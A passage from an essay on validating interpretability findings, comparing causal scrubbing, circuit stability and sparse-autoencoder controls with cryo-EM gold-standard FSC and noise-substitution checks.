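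Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The hypothesis scored 88% with added detail about how the first two heads work, 84% with added detail about the third, and 72% with both. The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis requires more swaps, and testing the most detailed one meant combining up to 51 inputs in a single run. A vague hypothesis can therefore score higher than a more precise and informative one.

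The percentage can also make a result sound better than it is. At "72% of performance", the network's loss was 1.22, which is worse than the loss of about 0.57 for a model that ignored the brackets and always gave the same odds. This comparison is a little harsh, because the network is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss.

The group also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. In a two-layer model, the simple account of this mechanism preserved only 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed information to flow along more paths, and made special assumptions about three heads in the first layer. Because they revised the hypothesis while watching the score, the 86% is more like an ordinary R value than R-free. A few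 broad revisions probably can't overfit much, but an automated search through thousands of hypotheses could. Redwood Research suggested such searches as a use for the method.

### False hypotheses with perfect scores

Causal scrubbing can also give a false hypothesis a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a network that adds up a list of numbers but always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is randomly 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that it doesn't affect the output. Scrubbing therefore replaces it with a random 1 or −1. Half the time nothing changes and the error stays at 2, a quarter of the time the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%. Checking the error on individual inputs would expose the problem.

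Redwood Research acknowledged several other limits. The method can't distinguish features that always occur together in the data, such as being a doctor and being a man in the imaginary translation model. It can make a swap only if the dataset contains a suitable input. If some heads normally suppress a shortcut, a hypothesis that leaves them out can score too well on inputs where the shortcut works.

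The developers also came to doubt what the percentage meant. A few months after publication, one commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In another comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris later wrote that low scores had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He added that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model, and that he would rather judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

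Others worried that the method is too strict. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replied that the swaps follow from the hypothesis, so if they damage performance, the hypothesis can't be quite true. Both can be right, because a hypothesis can be false as stated and still be a useful approximation, though the percentage alone doesn't show whether it is one.

According to Barez and colleagues, causal scrubbing remains one of two popular ways to validate a mechanism. The other is the interchange intervention, the matched swap that Sutter and colleagues used. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places this method within a general theory. An interchange intervention would show that the hypothesis about the sum is false, because the outputs of the network and the algorithm would differ on individual inputs even though the average error stayed the same.

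Many circuit studies test only faithfulness. In the version described in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), researchers run the network on a normal sentence but give every connection outside the circuit its activation from a corrupted one, for example with the second "John" changed to "Sally". This tests which connections matter, but not whether the components compute what researchers think they do. Stricter tests remain difficult. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies networks whose weights are mostly zero, which should make them unusually easy to explain, yet it acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

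### Explanations that work only on familiar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified each network by keeping as few as four dimensions of the vectors that determine which parts of the input the second attention layer draws on. On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

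The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that matter mainly for harder strings. Friedman and colleagues also tried making the layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. The simplified network then matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Unlike the simplified vectors, this version would lead a researcher to overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting.

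Similar gaps appeared in networks trained to complete Java code. A network with a simplified version of one attention head, which seems to copy earlier words, agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference, so a researcher who tested only that change would have missed the gap.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits on variants of the same task, such as name completion with two people or three. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept 200 for testing. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on each other's variant in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model reads a list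 of objects in boxes and must recall what a particular box contains. A circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Using more varied prompts to find the circuit doesn't fully solve this. Rai and colleagues used equal numbers of addition problems and box questions, and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit apparently combined two mechanisms, but researchers couldn't tell this from its high scores.

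Sometimes the tests are reassuring. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for copying rare and common words, but the circuits also worked on each other's words. Their accuracy depended heavily on the scoring, however, and rose by up to 85 percentage points when every outgoing connection from a circuit's components was kept, instead of only the connections in the circuit.

An explanation can predict where a model will fail. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), researchers found circuits for arithmetic problems written in digits, then measured whether models used them for problems written in words. Models that didn't use these circuits almost always failed, although using them did not guarantee success. Circuit use predicted success at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples.

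### A sealed test for a circuit

Researchers already use many of the parts needed for an equivalent of R-free. The closest existing system is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Users find circuits on training data, tune their methods on validation data and try them on a public test set. They upload the circuits to a server, which scores them on a private test set. In the name-completion task, the private sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark.

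The following protocol is a proposal that extends this system from comparing methods to testing a single explanation. Take the name-completion circuit as an example. The researchers first state which model, behaviour and inputs the explanation covers, and whether the circuit consists of whole heads or particular connections. Someone outside the analysis then prepares three sealed sets:

- new sentences of the same kind
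- sentences that differ in ways the explanation should survive, such as a third name or a passive construction
- interventions that the researchers have not tried, such as new combinations of heads to ablate or activations to swap

Testing on the third set requires an explanation precise enough for a program to calculate its prediction for an unseen intervention. The interventions should also include some that an opponent chose to make the explanation fail, like the damaging removals that exposed gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Asiaee shows how to test likely failures more often without distorting the average. If the test picks an intervention three times as often as Π would, that intervention's score gets a third of the weight.

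Near-duplicate prompts would leak information between the working and sealed sets, much as symmetry-related spots do in crystallography. The name-completion sentences use only 15 templates, so a random split would almost certainly put every template in both sets. Reserving whole templates and names for the sealed set would be better. If the organizer reserves three templates and a fifth of the names, about 51% of randomly generated two-name sentences contain only working material (0.8³) and 0.8% contain only reserved material (0.2³). The rest contain both and belong in neither set, but the organizer can generate more sentences to replace them.

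If the explanation does better on new names in old templates than on new names in new templates, it probably depends on the old templates. This comparison would still miss a dependence on their structure if the new templates differ only in wording, so researchers have to check that the new templates have different structures.

The organizer opens the sealed sets once, after the researchers have fixed the explanation. This is stricter than normal practice with R-free, which crystallographers watch throughout refinement. If the researchers revise the explanation after seeing the result, they need new sealed sets. Repeated submissions to a private leaderboard could gradually fit explanations to the hidden data, because users can keep whatever changes raise their scores. Asiaee's method lets researchers check a running average as often as they like and stop when the evidence is strong enough,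 but they still can't change the explanation and keep the old results.

For a circuit, the score could be the version of faithfulness that Mueller and colleagues use:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the scores for the two possible answers, C is the circuit alone, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The researchers would report f on the working data and on each sealed set of sentences, along with the gaps between these values. For the sealed interventions, they would report the share of correct predictions and, beside each result, the best score a rule could reach without the explanation. They would also show results for individual inputs, since errors can cancel in an average. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds a useful check, repeating the measurement with different kinds of ablation to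 see how much the effect changes.

For scores between 0 and 1, a simple formula in Asiaee gives the number of independent tests that guarantees a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of error of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 tests, and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. These numbers assume that each score lies between 0 and 1. Faithfulness can fall outside that range, so researchers would have to cap it or count wrong predictions instead. The tests must also be independent draws from the inputs the claim covers. A thousand sentences from three templates give strong evidence about those templates but much weaker evidence about sentences in general.

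| Part of the protocol | Existing practice | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs of the same kind | Mueller and colleagues use private sentences with new names and objects | Reserved templates and a check for leaks |
| Different inputs | Friedman and colleagues and Rai and colleagues test on new structures and task variants | Sealing these inputs until the explanation is final |
| Interventions | Redwood Research and Geiger and colleagues derive swaps from a hypothesis | Sealed interventions, some chosen by an opponent |
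| Reporting | Asiaee gives margins of error, and Chen compares scores with rules that ignore the explanation | Both, for every sealed set |

Sealing interventions is the least familiar part and the hardest to enforce. Anyone with a copy of the network can run almost any intervention, so a determined researcher could try thousands in advance and fit the explanation to them. Sealing mainly helps honest researchers avoid adjusting an explanation to pass a test they have already seen.

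## Comparing two independent analyses of split data

A sealed test works only if someone keeps part of the data hidden. Researchers can also split their data in two, run the whole analysis on each half, and see whether the results agree. Cryo-EM researchers now treat this as the standard check on a map. It exposes noise that the program has fitted, but not errors that both halves share.

### Agreement at each level of detail

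The Fourier shell correlation (FSC) compares two maps separately at each level of detail, from the long waves that make up the overall shape to the short ones that make up the fine detail. *Deep generative modeling for volume reconstruction in cryo-electron microscopy* gives the formula:

FSC(k) = Σ U(s)V(s)* / √(Σ|U(s)|² Σ|V(s)|²)

Here U(s) and V(s) are the same wave in the two maps, and the sums cover all the waves s at level of detail k. The asterisk reverses the phase of V(s), so a pair of waves adds most to the total when their phases agree. The FSC is 1 if the maps match perfectly at that level and about 0 if they are unrelated. For maps made from two halves of a dataset, it usually starts near 1 and falls at finer levels of detail as noise increases relative to signal. Researchers report the resolution as the finest detail at which the FSC is still above a chosen threshold.

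This makes sense only if the noise in the two maps is unrelated. Chen and colleagues describe how a common practice broke that condition. Researchers aligned all their images to one reference, refined it over many cycles, and split the images into halves only at the end. By then the program had adjusted each image to fit the reference and its noise. Both halves therefore reproduced the same noise, which the FSC measured as agreement.

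Suppose that, at some level of detail, each half-map contains signal with power S, noise fitted to the shared reference with power O, and random noise with power R. Then

FSC = (S + O) / (S + O + R)

and nothing in the curve distinguishes O from S.

### Keeping the halves apart

In the "gold-standard" procedure, researchers split the images at the start, refine each half against its own reference, and compare the two maps after refinement. The program still fits some noise, but different noise in each half, so this noise doesn't raise the FSC. In practice the separation is not quite total, because some programs calculate the FSC after every cycle and use it to set how much weight each level of detail gets in the next alignment. The halves therefore share the FSC curve but not their maps.

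The usual threshold of 0.143 is derived from how well the final map would correlate with a perfect map. With no fitted noise, the FSC between the half-maps is S/(S + R). Averaging the two maps keeps the signal and halves the noise power, so the final map would have a correlation of √(S/(S + R/2)) with a perfect map. This equals 0.5 when R = 6S, and the FSC between the half-maps is then 1/7, or 0.143. At that level, the final map still has three times as much noise power as signal power. A shared reference can easily cause the half-maps to reach the threshold by accident, because fitted noise with a sixth of the power of the random noise gives an FSC of 0.143 even if there is no signal.

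The 0.5 threshold for the final map is a convention, and researchers also use others. *Reliable cryo-EM resolution estimation with modified Fourier shell correlation* calls the resulting resolution subjective and says it is not the smallest distance at which two details can be told apart. *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* advises researchers to report resolution to no more than one decimal place.

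Nikolaus Grigorieff had concluded by about 2000 that a reliable FSC needs two independent references. In 2013, Chen and colleagues wrote that researchers had known of this remedy for at least 12 years but few had adopted it. The logical reason they gave was that a reference made from half the images is noisier, so it might align the images less accurately. The "cosmetic" reason was that fitted noise makes a map's resolution look better than it is, which impresses colleagues, referees and funders. Some researchers kept the shared reference and reported the resolution at a stricter threshold of 0.5. This makes the estimate more conservative, but the amount of fitted noise varies so much between procedures that no fixed threshold can correct for it.

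The name "gold-standard FSC" comes from a 2010 task force whose report is *Outcome of the First Electron Microscopy Validation Task Force Meeting* (Henderson, Sali and colleagues, 2012). According to *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*, splitting the data at the outset was one of the task force's key recommendations. Scheres and Chen then showed that the procedure did not lower the resolution. This is because, according to *RELION*, which describes the reconstruction program of that name, only coarse and medium detail is strong enough in a single image to guide its alignment, and at those levels a map from half the images is nearly the same as a map from all of them. Researchers can also combine the two maps at the end, so they don't discard any data.

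Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 43,758 images of beta-galactosidase. Separate halves in RELION gave a resolution of 6.4 Å with no sign of fitted noise. A shared reference in another program, Xmipp, gave 6.3 Å, which became 7.0 Å after they corrected for fitted noise using a noise-substitution control. Without the correction, the worse map would have appeared slightly better. The programs differ in other ways, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

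Readers often saw just a headline number. *Web-based visualisation and analysis of 3D electron-microscopy data from EMDB and PDB* reports that, in late 2013, FSC data were available for only 13 entries in the public archive of maps.

### Errors that both halves share

The gold standard relies on the two halves having no errors in common. If a researcher picks all the particles with one template and then splits them, both halves carry the template's bias, so comparing them won't reveal it. Chen and colleagues say that their test doesn't show whether a map has kept a bias from its starting model.

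Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis*, describe a simpler case. If N₁ images show the intended structure V₁ and N₂ show another structure V₂, the map is roughly

(N₁V₁ + N₂V₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

If a fifth of the images show the wrong structure, a random split leaves about the same proportion in each half. Both maps then become the same 80:20 mixture, and the FSC between them may be excellent. More images would only make the two mixtures more alike. A fifth is realistic, since Sorzano and colleagues put the false-positive rate of popular particle pickers at 10% to 30%.

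They argue that errors like this matter more than a program's freedom to fit noise. In their example, the program has to estimate only 8.6 million unknowns from 100,000 images containing 4 billion pixels. The pixel count overstates how much information the images contain, because each has 10 to 100 times as much noise as signal, but the argument about bias doesn't depend on that count. They recommend repeating the analysis with several algorithms, or at least with several random starts, and keeping only the images that are consistently classified together. Different algorithms are the better test, since repeated runs of one program share its assumptions.

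Researchers can also introduce a shared error after the split. They often multiply both maps by a mask that blanks out the area around the molecule. A mask with a sharp edge adds the same fine detail to both maps, which raises the FSC.

Another check, which Chen and colleagues also describe, is to leave fine detail out of the alignment. In one study of the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase, researchers aligned the images using only detail coarser than 15 Å and obtained a map at 8.7 Å, so the finer detail must have come from the images. Heymann (2015), in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, applied this check to the disputed HIV images from Mao and colleagues. With alignment limited to 20 Å, the resolution never got better than 18 Å, although Mao and colleagues had reported about 6 Å. This is stronger evidence against their map than the critics had in 2013, because it comes from the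 images.

### Finding the same circuit twice

Interpretability researchers could split their prompts in the same way, but they usually report a single circuit from a single dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were completing a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than the one given in the prompt.

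For the main test, they resampled the prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets and repeated the search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

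| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating new prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The order is surprising, because a new dataset should have at least as much sampling noise as a resampled one. The rows also cover different tasks, since there were no paraphrases for verb agreement. The table shows that circuits can be unstable, but it is weak evidence about which change matters most.

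Part of the instability comes from the network. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, it typically varied between prompts by about half its average. The faster approximations that most researchers use often varied by more than their average. Averaging over many prompts should show which connections are strongest. With 100 prompts and exact measurements, the uncertainty in a typical average would be about 5%. But a circuit includes only the connections above some cutoff, so a small change in the averages can add or remove connections near it.

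The choice of settings mattered even more. In the instruction-trained Llama model, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the year task. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs, and the two shared three of their 35 distinct connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). For name completion, the first of these versions and a third version found circuits that shared only one of 14 distinct connections. But both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so their low overlap is little evidence of how the model completes the sentence.

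Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is at least 0.8. They call this threshold tentative, and unlike 0.143, it has no derivation.

### How much overlap to expect

A Jaccard index is hard to judge without knowing what value to expect by chance. If two circuits have a and b connections, chosen at random from a network with N connections, they share ab/N connections on average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides example numbers from 75 circuits for a copying task, in which a model is given "A B C D", then unrelated words, then "A B C", and should predict D. The circuits come from five Pythia models, with three separately generated datasets for each of four ranges of word frequency and three for a mixture of those ranges.

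The table is based on two circuits of average size from the smallest and the largest model. The observed values are averages over pairs of circuits from different datasets with the same word-frequency range.

| | Pythia, 70 million parameters | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Connections in the network | 1,324 | 80,581 |
| Connections in each circuit | 409 | 2,256 |
| Shared connections expected by chance | 126 | 63 |
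| Jaccard index expected by chance | 0.18 | 0.014 |
| Observed Jaccard index | 0.795 | 0.385 |
| Shared connections this implies | 362 | 1,254 |

The larger model's two circuits share about 20 times as many connections as expected by chance, and the smaller model's share about three times as many. The larger model's index of 0.385 is therefore far from random, even though 44% of the connections in each of its circuits are missing from the other. A difference in size also limits the index. Circuits of 10 and 28 connections can't score above 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger contains the smaller.

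However, random circuits are an easy standard to beat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a harder one by comparing each task's circuit with the circuits for other tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half the examples.

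When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for random circuits containing 10% of the components. The circuits that two search methods found for the same task overlapped much less, with an index of 0.23.

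In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If two halves of a dataset produced the same circuit in this model, this might be because the method selects these blocks for almost any task. We would then learn little about the specific task from the agreement, just as two half-maps can agree because they share a template.

Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem, with high specificity but low agreement. Removing a task's own circuit reduced performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but the circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical example. That is still more than chance, since a neuron selected at random 10% of the time would almost never be selected in half of 1,000 examples. Sparse autoencoder features in one Gemma model behaved much like neurons. Researchers can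 therefore get high or low agreement from the same network by choosing the size of the units, so they should report specificity alongside agreement.

### An unreliable finding or several descriptions?

Researchers disagree about what low overlap means. Méloux and colleagues consider the instability large enough to undermine the practice of reporting single circuits, whatever its cause. They say the instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because better estimates might make the results more stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes low overlap as a sign that the search picks one of many interchangeable descriptions of the same computation.

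The argument that the descriptions are interchangeable is based on how the circuits perform. When a circuit from one dataset was tested on another with the same range of word frequency, it was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate as on its own dataset. Some connections appeared only in circuits for one frequency range, but adding them to a shared core helped on other ranges 81% to 97% as much as it did on that range. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

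The study includes a positive control to check that these tests can detect separate mechanisms. Six small transformers learned to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one, depending on the first token. Ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The control is convincing for mechanisms this distinct, but two mechanisms in a language model may be much more entangled.

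The two positions are more compatible than they appear. Many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found reproduced the model poorly, so low overlap between them is a sign of an unreliable search. The copying circuits worked even on each other's data, which makes the case for several descriptions much stronger. Similarly, the two reconstructions of TRPV1 used noticeably different particles but produced similar maps. Comparing what two circuits do is more informative than comparing their lists of connections.

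Still, success on each other's data shows only that both circuits produce the right answers. If a network has a main pathway and a backup, two circuits could pass this test by different routes, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether the Pythia models have independent pathways. Mahale's circuits in GPT-2 small differed in function as well as structure, so the copying result may not hold elsewhere. Even if every circuit describes the same mechanism, a second search may not support a claim about a particular connection. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches that used the same range of word frequency.

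A gold-standard split for circuits could combine these tests. Before any analysis, the researchers would divide the prompts into two halves, keeping each template in only one half. They would choose the cutoff and find a circuit separately in each half, then check whether the two circuits overlap more than expected by chance and more than either overlaps with another task's circuit. They would also run each circuit on the other half's prompts. They could then keep the connections found in both halves and test that smaller circuit on new data. Running a second search method in each half would help with biases that come from the method, which splitting the prompts does not address.

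### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders can give different results even on identical data, because their training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. If the features belong to the language model, different seeds should lead to roughly the same ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to the seed, based on a comparison of two seeds.

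Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, in the same order. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Only 42% were shared, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

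With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other run. The overlap was lower for larger autoencoders and higher for an older design, which may explain the earlier, more reassuring results. Even a feature with a good description could fail to reappear. The description of one feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

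In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. The average rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity.

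A feature can fail to return even when the autoencoder has captured the same information. Suppose one run learns four features a, b, c and d, all at right angles and with length 1, and another learns these:

½(a + b + c + d), ½(a + b − c − d), ½(a − b + c − d), ½(a − b − c + d)

The new features are also at right angles to each other and span the same four-dimensional space. But each has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old feature, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

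Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind, because the unstable features from different runs occupy similar regions of the activation space. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one run worked almost as well on another. But the regions are large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, and even two random regions of that size would overlap a great deal. The result suggests that researchers should trust individual unstable features less, but it doesn't show which set of features, if any, the model uses.

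Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders. This method requires the runs to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped.

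## Running the method where there is nothing to find

Two independent analyses can agree because the method tends to give the same answer whatever the data contain. Researchers can check for this by running the whole analysis on something that lacks what they are looking for. If they get the same result, the original result is no evidence for the structure or mechanism they expected. Balanov and colleagues did this with micrographs of pure noise and showed that a template can produce a false structure. To measure how much noise a program has fitted in a particular map, researchers need a control that stays close to the real data and lacks only the part in question.

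### Noise in place of fine detail

Chen and colleagues designed a control of this kind for cryo-EM. Researchers choose a level of detail, such as 10 Å, and make a second copy of their particle images in which everything finer than that is noise. They process both sets identically and calculate the Fourier shell correlation (FSC) between half-maps for each. The second set contains no real detail finer than 10 Å, so any agreement between its half-maps at those finer scales is false.

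The noise needs the same power as the detail it replaces, or the program might treat the two sets differently. Chen and colleagues first took the noise from an empty patch of ice beside each particle. They then tried keeping the amplitudes of the fine waves and randomizing their phases, which gave very similar results with less work. Either way, the program can still align the images, because alignment depends mostly on coarser detail. At 10 Å, the background in their images was already about 40 times as strong as the signal.

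The control also provides a correction. As before, the original images give an FSC of (S + O) / (S + O + R), where S, O and R are the power of the signal, the fitted noise and the random noise. Call this FSC_t. The noise-substituted images contain no fine signal, so they give

FSC_n = O / (O + R)

Combining the two gives the agreement that comes from real structure:

FSC_true = (FSC_t − FSC_n) / (1 − FSC_n) = S / (S + O + R)

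For example, if S is 2, O is 1 and R is 7, the original images give 0.30 and the control gives 0.125. The corrected value is 0.175/0.875, or 0.20. Subtraction alone would give 0.175, which is slightly too low.

The formula assumes that the program fits about as much noise in the control as in the original. Before this correction, the Xmipp map of beta-galactosidase looked better than it was. Fitted noise made up about a third of the agreement at 9 Å and half at 7 Å. The correction also removes most of the false agreement that a tight mask adds, but it becomes inaccurate if the mask has a completely sharp edge.

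Researchers have to choose the cutoff carefully. If it is too coarse, the control images align badly, the program fits less noise in them, and the original map looks better than it is. A cutoff that is too fine leaves hardly any signal beyond it to compare. Chen and colleagues suggest the resolution where the original FSC has fallen to 75% or 80%.

The test does not detect bias from the starting model, and it could hide a related problem. If researchers use a detailed template to pick "particles" from noise, the picks will share some of the template's fine detail. Randomizing the phases destroys that detail in the control, so the formula counts it as real signal. This control alone could not have settled the dispute over the HIV trimer.

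### Random weights and random tasks

Interpretability researchers can make a more thorough blank by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, which keeps the architecture but removes everything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues used this control on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. Some kinds of map still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the weights. A simple edge detector could draw the outline of a bird, and that outline would look like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird".

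In 2019, Hewitt and Liang tested probes by keeping the trained network and randomizing the task instead. In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains a probe to predict these labels from the network's activations. The network can't have learned the made-up labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorized which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and made-up labels with 90%, its selectivity is only 7 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has learned about grammar.

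### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

The random-weights control caused more of a stir when Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of these models:

- all weights replaced with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
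- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with its input embeddings replaced by noise, drawn afresh every time a token appears

The fresh noise breaks the link between the activations and the text, so descriptions of these features should do no better than chance.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each feature and then, in the fuzzing test, used the description to judge which marked tokens belonged to it. The scores for trained and randomized networks were much closer to each other than to the scores for fresh noise. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. The pattern held when the researchers used ten times as much training data for two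 of the models. They also trained very small autoencoders on the 1-billion-parameter model. The reconstruction measures clearly distinguished these from the full-sized ones, but the description scores did not.

A network with random weights can still have features that people can describe. It assigns the same starting vector to the word "small" every time, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. An autoencoder can learn a feature for it, and a description such as "the word small" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues' examples from randomized networks include features for "small" and "tasks", while one from a middle layer of the trained network responds to phrases about economic development.

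They measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activity:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the randomized ones. High entropy alone isn't a sign that a feature represents an abstract concept, since features from fresh noise also had high entropy. But in the largest model, the trained version had features with both high entropy and a good description score, and the randomized versions had none.

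It is less clear why sparse autoencoders suit the activations of random networks so well. Text may already consist of many sparse features that a random network preserves, or the random network may make its activations sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in toy experiments but did not settle the question.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter argued that single-token features explain the similar scores, because they are the easiest kind for a language model to describe. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had tried this control in 2023 on a one-layer model. The researchers there also found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others, and they concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would provide.

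The two sides mostly agree about the facts. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may well capture something extra from trained networks, and their entropy measurements suggest that they do. But their result discredits the average description score, which matters because researchers rely on such averages to decide whether an autoencoder has worked.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A later control leaves the language model unchanged and randomizes part of the autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder stores a direction for each feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one of these at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

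The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family. In the probing test, a classifier has to recognize a concept, such as a text's language, from a single feature. In the editing test, researchers transfer feature values, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. The table shows averages over three runs for one layer and one autoencoder design.

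| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

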